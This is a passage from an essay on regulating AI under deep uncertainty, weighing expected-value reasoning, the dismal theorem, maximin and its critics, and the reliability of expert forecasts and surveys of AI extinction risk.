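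Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 gives conditions under which the first pattern holds for society as a whole. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, an analyst has to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty averages over many possible widths, including some large ones, and the averaged curve has a fat tail. More data help, but no finite amount makes the tail thin. Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Far out in the tail, the damage then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

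He didn't take the infinity literally. His own calculations avoided it by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies, and λ came from this assumption. But he argued that this does not solve the practical problem, because the answer, though finite, depends heavily on where the analyst sets the minimum, and nobody has much idea where that should be.

Climate change was his main example. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other nightmare scenarios, along with pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation, and thought each might deserve its own analysis. His intuition in 2009 was that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, so the probability of a large strike is low and fairly well established. He judged each risk by how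 much people know that would limit the probability of extreme outcomes. By that test, AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the theorem's mathematics but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that its conditions are limited and leave out a wide range of uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected first to the assumption that approaching zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose that a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. On this assumption, society should pay whether the probability of impact is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. He thought real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when removing it is extremely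 expensive, as individuals accept some risk of death.

A fat tail is also not enough by itself to produce the infinite result. In his simplified model, that result appears only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is greater than 1 + *k*, where *k* describes the tail and a smaller *k* means a fatter one. The coefficient measures how fast an extra unit of consumption gains value as people get poorer. At a value of 2, which Weitzman used, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

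To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% within about a decade in 11% of his observations, and by more than half in 1.1%. His estimates of *k* were about 4.2 for all these declines and 2.4 for the worst. Even with the lower estimate, the theorem would require a risk aversion of about 3.4, well above Weitzman's 2, so Nordhaus found no sign that it applied.

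This is reassuring about slumps and civil wars, but much less so about extinction. Every country in the sample had neighbours that could trade with it, lend to it or take in its refugees, and no sample of past national disasters can include human extinction. Nordhaus had a better argument for climate change itself. He took ice cores covering 400,000 years as evidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A firm upper limit of this kind rules out the infinite result, but there is no similar record from which to set a limit on the harm AI could do.

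But extinction limits how large the loss can be. Phillips-Robins points out that, on the usual measure, nothing worse can happen to human welfare, and that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible. (Someone who thinks endless suffering would be worse than no future will not accept this limit.) If the limit holds, the expected loss from AI cannot be infinite. The open question is then how likely extinction is and how much it matters, as in the table above.

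The reply most relevant to regulation is that the dismal theorem contains no policies. Nordhaus showed that an enormous expected loss need not affect a decision. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice among measures. He also suggested a test, using building codes in earthquake country. A planner works out the best distance from the fault line while ignoring any earthquake rarer than one in a hundred years, then includes the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year one and so on. If the best distance stays at about 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes don't matter. If it moves a little and settles, they matter but the analysis still works. If it goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, there is no best policy to find. A regulator could test an AI rule the same way, by adding less and less likely disasters and seeing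 whether the preferred rule changes.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Philosophers call a related difficulty fanaticism. Even when every number is finite, a tiny probability of a large enough loss outweighs everything else. Suppose one programme will reduce air pollution and save 3,000 lives, worth $18 billion at $6 million each, and another funds research that might prevent human extinction. If extinction is valued at Posner's $600 trillion, the research is the better choice if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than three in 100,000. If the loss is valued at 8 billion lives at $6 million each, a reduction of four in ten million is enough. Counting future generations lowers the required reduction further, eventually to a level that no study could distinguish from zero.

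Posner's own example was the particle accelerator, which some scientists had suggested might create a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a tiny, extremely dense sphere. The chance was extraordinarily small, but if extinction counts as a large enough loss, even that chance could justify banning the machines. By the same reasoning, anyone could stop any project by claiming that it might end the world. This problem is called Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by promising or threatening something fantastically large.

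Phillips-Robins sets out an argument against ignoring such small probabilities. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is clearly better than the certainty of saving one. A very slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still, and so does each further step of the same kind. After enough steps the chance of success is almost nil, yet each option seemed better than the one before. Phillips-Robins thinks that anyone who rejects the last option must say at which step the exchange became a bad one.

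Limiting what can be at stake helps somewhat. If only people now alive count, the sequence stops at 8 billion lives, and a chance below one in 8 billion of saving them all cannot outweigh saving one life for certain. But this limit excludes only extremely small probabilities. Phillips-Robins relies more on our general idea of how much good public programmes usually do. If a calculation for one of them yields a benefit millions of times larger, the calculation is most likely wrong. On some models of how to weigh such claims, the probability falls so fast as the claimed benefit grows that the expected value goes down. So he wants officials to begin with the numbers but to distrust any result that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous effect, unless they can also explain in words why the danger is real.

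This is a fair answer to the stranger with the fantastic promise and probably to the strangelet. It would also apply to an AI disaster if the only reason to take it seriously were the size of the possible harm. It has much less force where there is separate evidence of how a system could cause mass death. Nor does it apply to someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. The difficulty also affects both sides, because if a tiny chance of extinction could be enough to forbid an AI system, a tiny chance that the system would prevent extinction, say by stopping a pandemic, could be enough to require it.

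### Which versions need Knightian uncertainty

The expected-value version requires a probability, or at least a range of probabilities that all lead to the same decision. The premium requires one too, because it is added to an expected loss. Both are therefore rules for risk, and someone who thinks Knightian uncertainty is a confused idea can accept them. Phillips-Robins is close to this position. He rejects maximin and holds that officials always act on some implicit probability, but he wants them to take catastrophes much more seriously.

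The dismal theorem doesn't depend on Knightian uncertainty either. Although Weitzman often wrote about how little anyone knew, he gave every unknown quantity a probability distribution. He took the result as evidence that ordinary expected-utility theory can explain why people fear a poorly understood danger more than a well-measured one.

Only the maximin version depends on probabilities being unavailable. An official who believes that AI has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing extinction can use the table above to defend expensive precautions without appealing to Knightian uncertainty. If the official instead says that no probability can be given, they cannot use the table and must either show that maximin is a reasonable rule in that situation or find another rule.

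## When maximin is a reasonable rule, and the objections to it

An official who cannot give a probability needs some other reason to choose by the worst case. The best-known attempt to supply one is by the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would turn out rich or poor, talented or not. He called this imagined situation the original position. He argued that people in it would follow maximin, and would therefore make the worst-off group as well off as possible. But he described maximin as "a maxim, a rule of thumb" for special circumstances, not as a rule for decisions in general.

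### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls thought maximin was reasonable when three things are true:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin secures. This is the low-stakes-gain condition.
- The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

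An example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner shows why each condition is needed. Under option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is plainly the sensible choice. Sunstein points out that A may be better if the chance of being shot is only one in ten million. Caution is also less obviously right if your child needs a medicine that costs exactly $100. And if the bad outcome of A were a slightly harder slap, most people would try for the $100.

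The three conditions can hold to different degrees. Rawls wrote that they support maximin best in combination, and that maximin applies most clearly when all three hold to the highest degree. Sunstein compares such a case to a "negative freeroll", a gamble in which you can lose but cannot win anything you really want.

Rawls could ensure that his conditions held because he designed the original position, but a regulator has to find out whether they hold. The low-stakes-gain condition is especially hard to check, since it depends on what the chooser cares about, and a regulator chooses for millions of people who care about different things. In the invented example of the AI system, restriction gives up 60 units of benefit if the system is safe, which could mean losing a small convenience for most people and a cure for a few.

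### Gardiner's principle and Elster's narrower case

Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for regulators in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). When all three hold, he argued, society should take precautions against the worst case. He added a plausibility threshold, under which the worst case must be "realistic", so that officials consider only credible threats. Otherwise anyone could block a proposal by imagining a dreadful enough result. (Sunstein noticed a puzzle here, since calling a threat unrealistic already implies something about its probability.)

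Gardiner thought that reasonable people could see both climate change and genetically modified crops as meeting the conditions. The complexity of the climate system prevents reliable probability estimates, and the damage from climate change may be catastrophic. On the condition that the gains forgone matter little, he argued that the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable for the world economy, especially compared with the possible damage. Sunstein finds it implausible that society does or should care so little about this cost. Countries that followed maximin on climate change would spend a great deal immediately, energy prices would almost certainly rise steeply, and unemployment and poverty would probably increase.

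This reply is weaker against Gardiner's argument than it may seem, but only because Gardiner has moved away from Rawls. Rawls asks whether the chooser wants the gains, while Gardiner asks whether society can bear the sacrifice and whether it is small compared with the disaster. A family may care a good deal about its summer holiday and still give it up to repair a gas leak. Gardiner's condition covers many more real decisions, but it is not obvious how to compare the sacrifice with the disaster without probabilities.

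Another criticism is that no single principle can cover precaution. Gardiner claimed that his principle matches our intuitions about the central environmental cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together match them better. These practices differ too much to rank from weak to strong, so it makes little sense to place Gardiner's principle in the middle of such a scale. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "core", but an official could accept it and still find Gardiner's conditions useful for one kind of decision.

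The social theorist Jon Elster defended a narrower use of maximin in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). He thought it was the right rule when the chooser can identify the worst outcomes and the options share the same best outcome. Choosing the option with the better worst case then sacrifices nothing if things go well, so the low-stakes-gain condition looks easy to meet. Elster's example was nuclear power, and it has aged badly. He considered sun, wind and water too doubtful to be more than interesting side options, and Sunstein asks what implicit probability judgment lay behind that view. Elster did not need the probability of a nuclear accident, but he still relied on a forecast to decide which alternatives to compare seriously.

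### Sunstein's four conditions

In 2020, Sunstein described four situations in which he found maximin attractive. His conditions are looser than Rawls's, since any one of them may be enough. In three of the four, though, an official can argue for maximin entirely in terms of probabilities.

Expected value can lead to the same precaution as maximin when the worst outcome is fairly likely, unlikely but enormous, or part of a fat tail. But the two rules can also lead to different choices, as when an official can remove a 20% chance of losing $50 billion only by paying $12 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the official needs a further reason to pay, such as a premium for secondary losses.

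The remaining situation is Knightian uncertainty. Here nobody can check maximin against an expected value, so the rule has to stand on its own merits. (Sunstein's summary of the article exists in two wordings. The November 2019 draft has the phrase "a terrible idea", which the journal's version softens to "not a good idea". The journal's version also describes fat tails more conventionally, as very bad outcomes that are more probable than usual.)

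### A rule for easy cases

Rawls's conditions may make maximin correct but useless, because hardly anyone needs a theory to choose well when they hold. If a society could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for one dollar, it obviously should. Sunstein gives another example, in which the best outcome of either policy is a wonderful life for everyone. The worst outcome of the first policy is that two people's lives are only nearly wonderful, while the worst outcome of the second is that everyone's life is horrible.

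Sunstein largely accepts this objection. Real disputes are seldom so easy, because removing an uncertain danger usually brings costs and risks of its own. Precautions may also become more expensive or less effective as officials try to remove the last of a danger. Maximin is safe but seldom needed if it keeps the low-stakes-gain condition. Dropping the condition extends the rule to the decisions that people argue about, but it also removes Rawls's reason for following the rule. Sunstein notes that some writers on the environment would follow maximin even at significant cost, and he thinks this is far from obviously right.

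The charge of triviality goes a little too far, however. Governments do not reliably take even cheap precautions, since they often treat a small chance of disaster as zero and leave the expense to their successors. A principle that required only cheap precautions could still prevent a catastrophe, though it would not help with an expensive one, such as a general halt to a valuable technology.

### Infinite risk aversion

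The economist John Harsanyi raised a different objection to Rawls in "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975). He imagined someone in New York with two job offers. One is tedious and badly paid but close to home. The other is interesting and well paid but in Chicago, and taking it means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin favours the tedious job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought that a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. In his view, people in the original position should assume an equal chance of occupying each place in society, which would lead them to choose the highest average welfare instead of the best minimum.

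Kenneth Arrow and Richard Musgrave raised the related objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Most people will give up something to avoid a gamble, but not everything. Musgrave wrote in 1974 that even when the stakes are great, people may accept a somewhat lower minimum for a chance at larger gains.

The AI table shows what "infinite" means here. Restricting the system gives up 60 units if it is safe and saves 980 if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is one in a million, an official who still restricts the system must count each unit saved from catastrophe at least about 61,000 times as heavily as a unit of ordinary benefit. At one in a billion, the factor is about 61 million. Maximin requires restriction however small the chance, so no finite factor is enough.

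Sunstein answers that the objection assumes known probabilities. Refusing to fly looks absurd because Harsanyi's traveller knows that planes rarely crash. An official facing Knightian uncertainty has no such knowledge, so critics have no grounds for saying that the official is exaggerating a small risk. This reply works only if Knightian uncertainty really occurs, which Milton Friedman and many other economists have denied. Sunstein also concedes that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty. If officials know only that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still force them to eliminate it, no matter what they had to give up.

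His reply is correct, but a critic can restate much of the objection without mentioning probabilities. Maximin ranks even a slight improvement in the worst outcome above any improvement in the best outcome, however large. In the earlier variation on the AI table, following it meant giving up a benefit of a million to avoid one extra unit of loss. Not knowing the odds does not make that choice attractive. Rawls avoided such cases with the low-stakes-gain condition, so a defender who drops the condition to make maximin less trivial has to answer them.

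The economist David Kelsey suggested an answer in 1993 to the objection that maximin sacrifices a large gain for a slight improvement. If a chooser can only rank the outcomes from better to worse, "large" and "slight" have no meaning. Sunstein replies that decision makers can often say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. This seems right for a regulator comparing the loss of an investment with the loss of a city. If so, the regulator has information that maximin doesn't use.

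### Many hazards and one budget

Maximin becomes harder to apply when there is more than one catastrophe to prevent. Sunstein imagines a society facing ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes to which it cannot assign probabilities. It also faces an equal number of other hazards, which range from bad to extremely bad and have known probabilities between 1% and 90%. It can eliminate any of these hazards at a high cost. Under maximin, the society spends its money on the catastrophes first, and after dealing with even one of them it might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. The problem is worst for a poorly informed society, because maximin requires it to spend money on every catastrophe whose probability it doesn't know.

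Applied strictly to the whole list, maximin has an even stranger result. Suppose each of twenty hazards could cause human extinction, and the society can afford to eliminate ten. The worst possible outcome is extinction whether or not it does, so strict maximin gives no reason to spend anything. It also gives no reason to adopt a measure that makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. For example, a safety inspection that catches nine dangerous AI systems in ten would leave the worst case unchanged if the tenth could still kill everyone.

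People who defend strong precautions presumably don't mean this. They think removing ten of twenty threats to humanity and running an inspection that usually works are both well worth doing. But to say how much such partial protection is worth, they need probabilities or some other standard that goes beyond the worst case.

### A rough test without probabilities

Sunstein's own standard is a crude form of cost-benefit analysis that compares the stakes without multiplying them by probabilities. An official asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by following maximin. The official may be able to answer both questions even when nobody can say how likely each outcome is.

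Sunstein illustrates the test with two options. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better. Whether this is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. If 15 is much better than 10 and hardly anyone would notice the difference between −5 and −6, maximin is a poor choice. It is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is somebody's life.

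Sunstein's regulatory example is a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires the ban, because a ban avoids the possible $10 million loss. But a country that can easily absorb that loss has little reason to give up the chance of $2 billion. Sunstein would consider maximax in cases like this.

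He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not lead to extremely significant losses. He drops Rawls's requirement that the chooser hardly care about the gains, and instead compares the sizes of the gains and losses. Expensive precautions can therefore meet his conditions if they prevent something far worse.

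The test has two weaknesses. First, as Sunstein acknowledges, officials must be able to say at least roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. They might not be able to do so when comparing the deaths in a pandemic with the damage from an enormously expensive effort to control it. Second, officials may assume a probability without noticing. Suppose an official compares the 60 units that restriction gives up with the 980 that it could save, and simply favours the larger number. With two options and two possible states, this gives the same answer as assuming that danger and safety are equally likely. That assumption is the principle of insufficient reason, which Sunstein rejects as "essentially arbitrary". The test is more reliable when the stakes are so unequal that the choice would be the same under many different weightings.

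### How pessimistic to be

Arrow and the economist Leonid Hurwicz worked on the same problem in a 1972 paper, setting out conditions that a rational choice should satisfy when the chooser knows nothing about the likelihood of the possible states. One is that dividing a state into two identical ones should make no difference. (The principle of insufficient reason fails this condition, as when the analyst divided "safe" into seventeen ways of being safe.) Another is that the chooser should not prefer an option that is worse in every state. They proved that under their conditions only the best and worst outcomes of each option can matter.

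Their result leaves open how to balance the best outcome against the worst. A common way to do so is to give the worst outcome a weight α between 0 and 1 and the best outcome the remaining weight:

value of an option = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

If α is 1, the chooser is completely pessimistic and the rule is maximin. If α is 0, the rule is maximax. α reflects the chooser's attitude, not an estimate of how likely the worst outcome is. Permitting the AI system is worth 100 − 1,100α and restricting it is worth 40 − 60α, so the official restricts it when α is above about 5.8%. This matches the probability threshold found earlier because the example has only two states. In general, the threshold for α is the amount restricting gives up in the best case, divided by the sum of that amount and the amount it saves in the worst case.

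| Choice | Given up in the best case | Saved in the worst case | Cautious option wins when α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/−5 against 15/−6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Ban or allow the technology | $2 billion | $10 million | 99.5% |
| Restrict or permit the AI system | 60 | 980 | 5.8% |
| Elster's case, with equal best outcomes | 0 | any amount | 0% |

The figures make Sunstein's test more precise. Only an almost total pessimist would ban the technology in his example. In the invented AI case, even an optimist who gave 90% of the weight to the best outcome would restrict the system. In Elster's case, a pure optimist is indifferent and everyone else chooses caution. Officials with very different temperaments can agree when the tipping point is close to 0% or 100%, but the decision depends more on how pessimistic they are when it is nearer the middle.

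Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that under genuine uncertainty maximax is as rational as maximin, and so is any weighting between them. Proverbs such as "better safe than sorry" lead people to assume otherwise, but other proverbs, such as "nothing ventured, nothing gained", favour taking chances. He concludes that American courts should not force agencies to assume the worst.

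One of Vermeule's examples is the Yellowstone grizzly bear. The Fish and Wildlife Service decided to take it off the list of threatened species, although whitebark pine, an important source of its food, was in decline. The agency expected the bears to adapt because they eat many things and had managed through earlier shortages. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 2011 because no data showed that the population would remain stable without the pine. Vermeule objects that no data showed the opposite either. In effect, the court replaced the agency's optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one without showing why it was better.

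American regulators have also tried requiring agencies to consider worst cases. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which writes the rules for federal environmental reviews, told agencies to discuss the worst case whenever they could not obtain important information at reasonable cost. Agencies then felt obliged to write about speculative and implausible disasters. The council dropped the requirement in 1986 and asked instead for a summary of the credible evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the change three years later, saying that the old rule had threatened to distort decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms. Agencies had to describe the worst case but did not have to base their decisions on it, so the rule's failure is weak evidence against maximin, though it does show why Gardiner wanted a plausibility threshold.

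Vermeule is right that the mathematics does not make pessimism the only rational choice. But "rational" here means little more than consistent, and a government that risked its whole population in the hope of the best possible outcome would be consistent too. His conclusion also concerns only what judges may demand of agencies. He accepts that presidents and legislators may decide how cautious agencies should be. On his view, a legislature could order regulators to assume the worst about AI, but it could not claim that decision theory required the order.

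### What people choose when asked

Vermeule also complains that writers on uncertainty tend to treat pessimistic rules as intuitively better, which does not help a reader who lacks the intuition. Surveys in Sunstein's 2006 article suggest that many people lack it. In one, 85.5% of 173 law students rejected maximin, as did 63% of 71 respondents to another question.

The samples are small, and the margin of error for the 71 respondents is about 11 percentage points either way. The results still differ too much for the gap to be due to chance, so the answer evidently depends on the question or on who is answering it. The respondents also had nothing at stake. Even a perfect survey would have limited value, as Sunstein now says of research based on intuitions, because it shows what people believe but may reveal little about what rationality requires.

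He finds some indirect support for his own approach in experiments, described by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in 1992, in which people decided how a group should distribute goods and services. Most participants rejected both maximising the average, which Harsanyi favoured, and Rawls's principle of allowing inequality only if it benefits the worst-off. They preferred to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. By analogy, a society might insist on avoiding outcomes below some limit and otherwise pursue the largest gains. But a regulator facing an uncertain catastrophe may have no option that guarantees survival, whereas the participants could guarantee their minimum.

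### A rule for a range of probabilities

Most officials know something about the odds but can't state them exactly. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maxmin expected utility, is meant for this situation. It compares options by their lowest expected value across the known range of odds.

In the AI example, the rule restricted the system when the risk range was 1% to 10% and permitted it when the range was 1% to 5%. The bottom of the range makes no difference, so two officials who accept the same upper limit can agree on what to do even if they disagree about whether the risk could be as low as one in a million.

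The rule also handles the case that Sunstein conceded to the economists. If the chance of danger lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, the lowest expected values are about 99 for permitting and 40 for restricting, so the regulator permits, whereas under plain maximin the regulator would have restricted. As the range widens towards 0% to 100%, the two rules converge, because the lowest expected value of each option approaches the value of its worst outcome.

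Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from several assumptions, including uncertainty aversion. Roughly, if you are indifferent between two options, you should like a mixture of them at least as much, because the mixture may reduce your exposure to the unknown odds. For example, when the coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, a cautious chooser turns down the bet on heads and the bet on tails if each is offered separately. But both bets together cost $100 and pay $110 however the coin lands, so the same chooser accepts the pair for a certain profit of $10.

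Vermeule points out that rationality does not require uncertainty aversion, and that a theorist could start from different assumptions. A consistent optimist might compare the highest expected values instead. For the range of 1% to 10%, these are 89 for permitting and 39.4 for restricting, so the optimist would permit the system that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule restricts. Knowing a range leaves fewer cases in which pessimists and optimists disagree, but an official in one of those cases still has to justify being cautious.

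### Caution on behalf of others

One justification is that governments take risks with other people's lives. The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, starts by observing that reasonable people differ in how they balance avoiding bad outcomes against pursuing good ones. Someone might prefer near-certain success as a lawyer to a 10% chance of a musical career worth ten times as much, and someone else might prefer the chance at the musical career. On her view, both can be rational, even if they agree on every probability and how good every outcome would be.

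In her theory, each person has a risk function, which converts the probability of doing better into a weight. A cautious person might square the probability, so the 10% chance of musical success gets a weight of only 1%. In the AI table, squaring gives the extra benefit of a safe system a weight of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the chance of danger. The official then restricts the system when *p* is above about 2.9%, instead of 5.8%. Unlike maximin, this method gives some weight to the better outcomes, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the danger.

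Buchak then argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, so we should take a risk for them only if all reasonable people would take it. Applied to climate change, this supports very costly limits on human activity, even if the risk of disaster is fairly small. The argument gives a government a reason for caution that a private gambler does not have, and it is a better answer to Vermeule than a proverb. How the argument applies is less clear when the precaution could kill some of those people, since a very cautious person might fear that more than the risk it is meant to reduce.

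Being "as cautious as a reasonable person could be" is also less cautious than maximin. Buchak thinks it would be unreasonable to choose law over music if the chance of musical success were 98%, but maximin would ignore that probability. Her *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known, is a better basis for both Rawls's principle and the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. If she is right, Sunstein has put too much emphasis on Knightian uncertainty, because the case for strong precautions would not depend on the odds being unknown. But an official who used her risk-weighted method to decide about AI would still need at least a rough probability of catastrophe.

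## Whether AI catastrophe is credible and whether it can be given a probability

Milton Friedman would have told that official that a rough probability is always available. If so, nobody ever faces Knightian uncertainty, about AI or anything else. Even if Friedman was wrong, a defender of maximin still has to show that AI is a case of Knightian uncertainty and that an AI catastrophe is realistic enough to plan for.

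### Whether everyone already has a probability

Friedman followed Leonard Savage in treating a probability as a person's degree of belief, which others can infer from the person's choices. Many people would say they can't put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work. Phillips-Robins, who agrees with Friedman, thinks they would surely refuse to ride if they considered an attack at all likely.

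The Dutch book argument adds that it is irrational to do without probabilities. Suppose you pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an AI catastrophe happens this century, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. You have spent $1.20 on two tickets that will pay exactly $1 between them. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book. To be safe from one, your prices have to obey the laws of probability, so the prices of these two tickets must add up to $1. If you would buy or sell the first ticket at 10 cents, you have in effect put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. (Nobody could collect on that ticket if the catastrophe were extinction, which is one reason betting markets are not much help here.)

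All this assumes that you will take one side of any bet, which many critics find far-fetched. A wary person might buy either ticket for less than 30 cents, sell either for more than 70 cents, and refuse every offer in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against those prices, and they imply only that the probability is between 30% and 70%.

Phillips-Robins answers that officials, unlike gamblers, cannot decline to bet. Any climate policy, even "do nothing", is a bet that its benefits will exceed its costs, and society loses if the bet is a bad one. This is true, but a single choice reveals very little about the chooser's beliefs. In the invented AI table, an official who maximises expected value restricts the system whenever the chance of danger is above about 5.8%. A decision to restrict is therefore consistent with a probability of 6% or 90%, or with an official who follows maximin and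 has no number in mind. A long series of decisions would narrow the possibilities. The argument gives officials a good reason to be consistent from one decision to the next, but it doesn't give them evidence they lack. Friedman's claim is also not always true as a description, because the people in Ellsberg's test who prefer the known urn for both colours are not acting on any single probability.

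Jon Elster replied that we can always get someone to state a probability, but that it may not deserve to guide what we do. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubted that anyone would contemplate acting on it. Sunstein makes the same point with his two Labradors, whose reactions to cars and strange noises imply probabilities even though the dogs may know nothing about the risk. Knight was asking whether there are good grounds for a number, and people's behaviour can't settle that.

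Phillips-Robins accepts that biases distort people's guesses, but he thinks the remedy is to make better guesses. He argues that rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle are just as open to bias, and that officials can work through a question systematically and improve their estimates as they learn. This is good advice when officials have evidence to learn from, but the dispute about AI is mostly over whether they do.

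### Where a number could come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They also argued that a government that limits people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation of how the forecast was made.

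One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit to earlier failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. For extinction through AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which is what we most need to know.

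Another method is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They can extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts to larger ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, some forecasters have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control the system.

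The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting political and economic events) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the published graph, so these two groups' estimates are at least a hundredfold apart. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The written reasons mostly contained no models. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe us out.

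### Why a good record does not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on whoever has predicted other things best to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that she reports anything below 1% as 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure, from their scores alone, that the first forecaster is better?

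If the second forecaster's floor is ε, the two differ on only a fraction ε of the events, and their scores differ little even on those. Averaged over all events, the difference in score is roughly proportional to ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and to ε³ under the Brier score, another common rule. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts and a trillion, respectively. Nobody has a record that long, so a forecaster could be excellent on elections and wildly wrong about rare disasters without anyone finding out.

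They also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to guess high. This last reason seems weak for extinction, since nobody would be left to impose the penalty. The essay also sets aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because its authors think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people. That may be a good principle of government, but it isn't evidence about whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

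### Newer figures

AI Impacts runs one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. It conducted the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of about 18% for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the survey combined three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

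The median had been 5% a year earlier. A regulator who used the median in the invented AI table would have permitted the system in 2023 and restricted it in 2024, although the mean had hardly moved, from 16.2% to 18.3%. I would not want a licensing decision to depend on the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and it can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind.

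Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited responded, and the 51% who gave a probability of at least 10% were some 760 people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he refused to take part in the previous round because he thought many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings got similar answers. This is reassuring about the wording, but it doesn't show that people who declined to answer, as Dietterich did, would have agreed.

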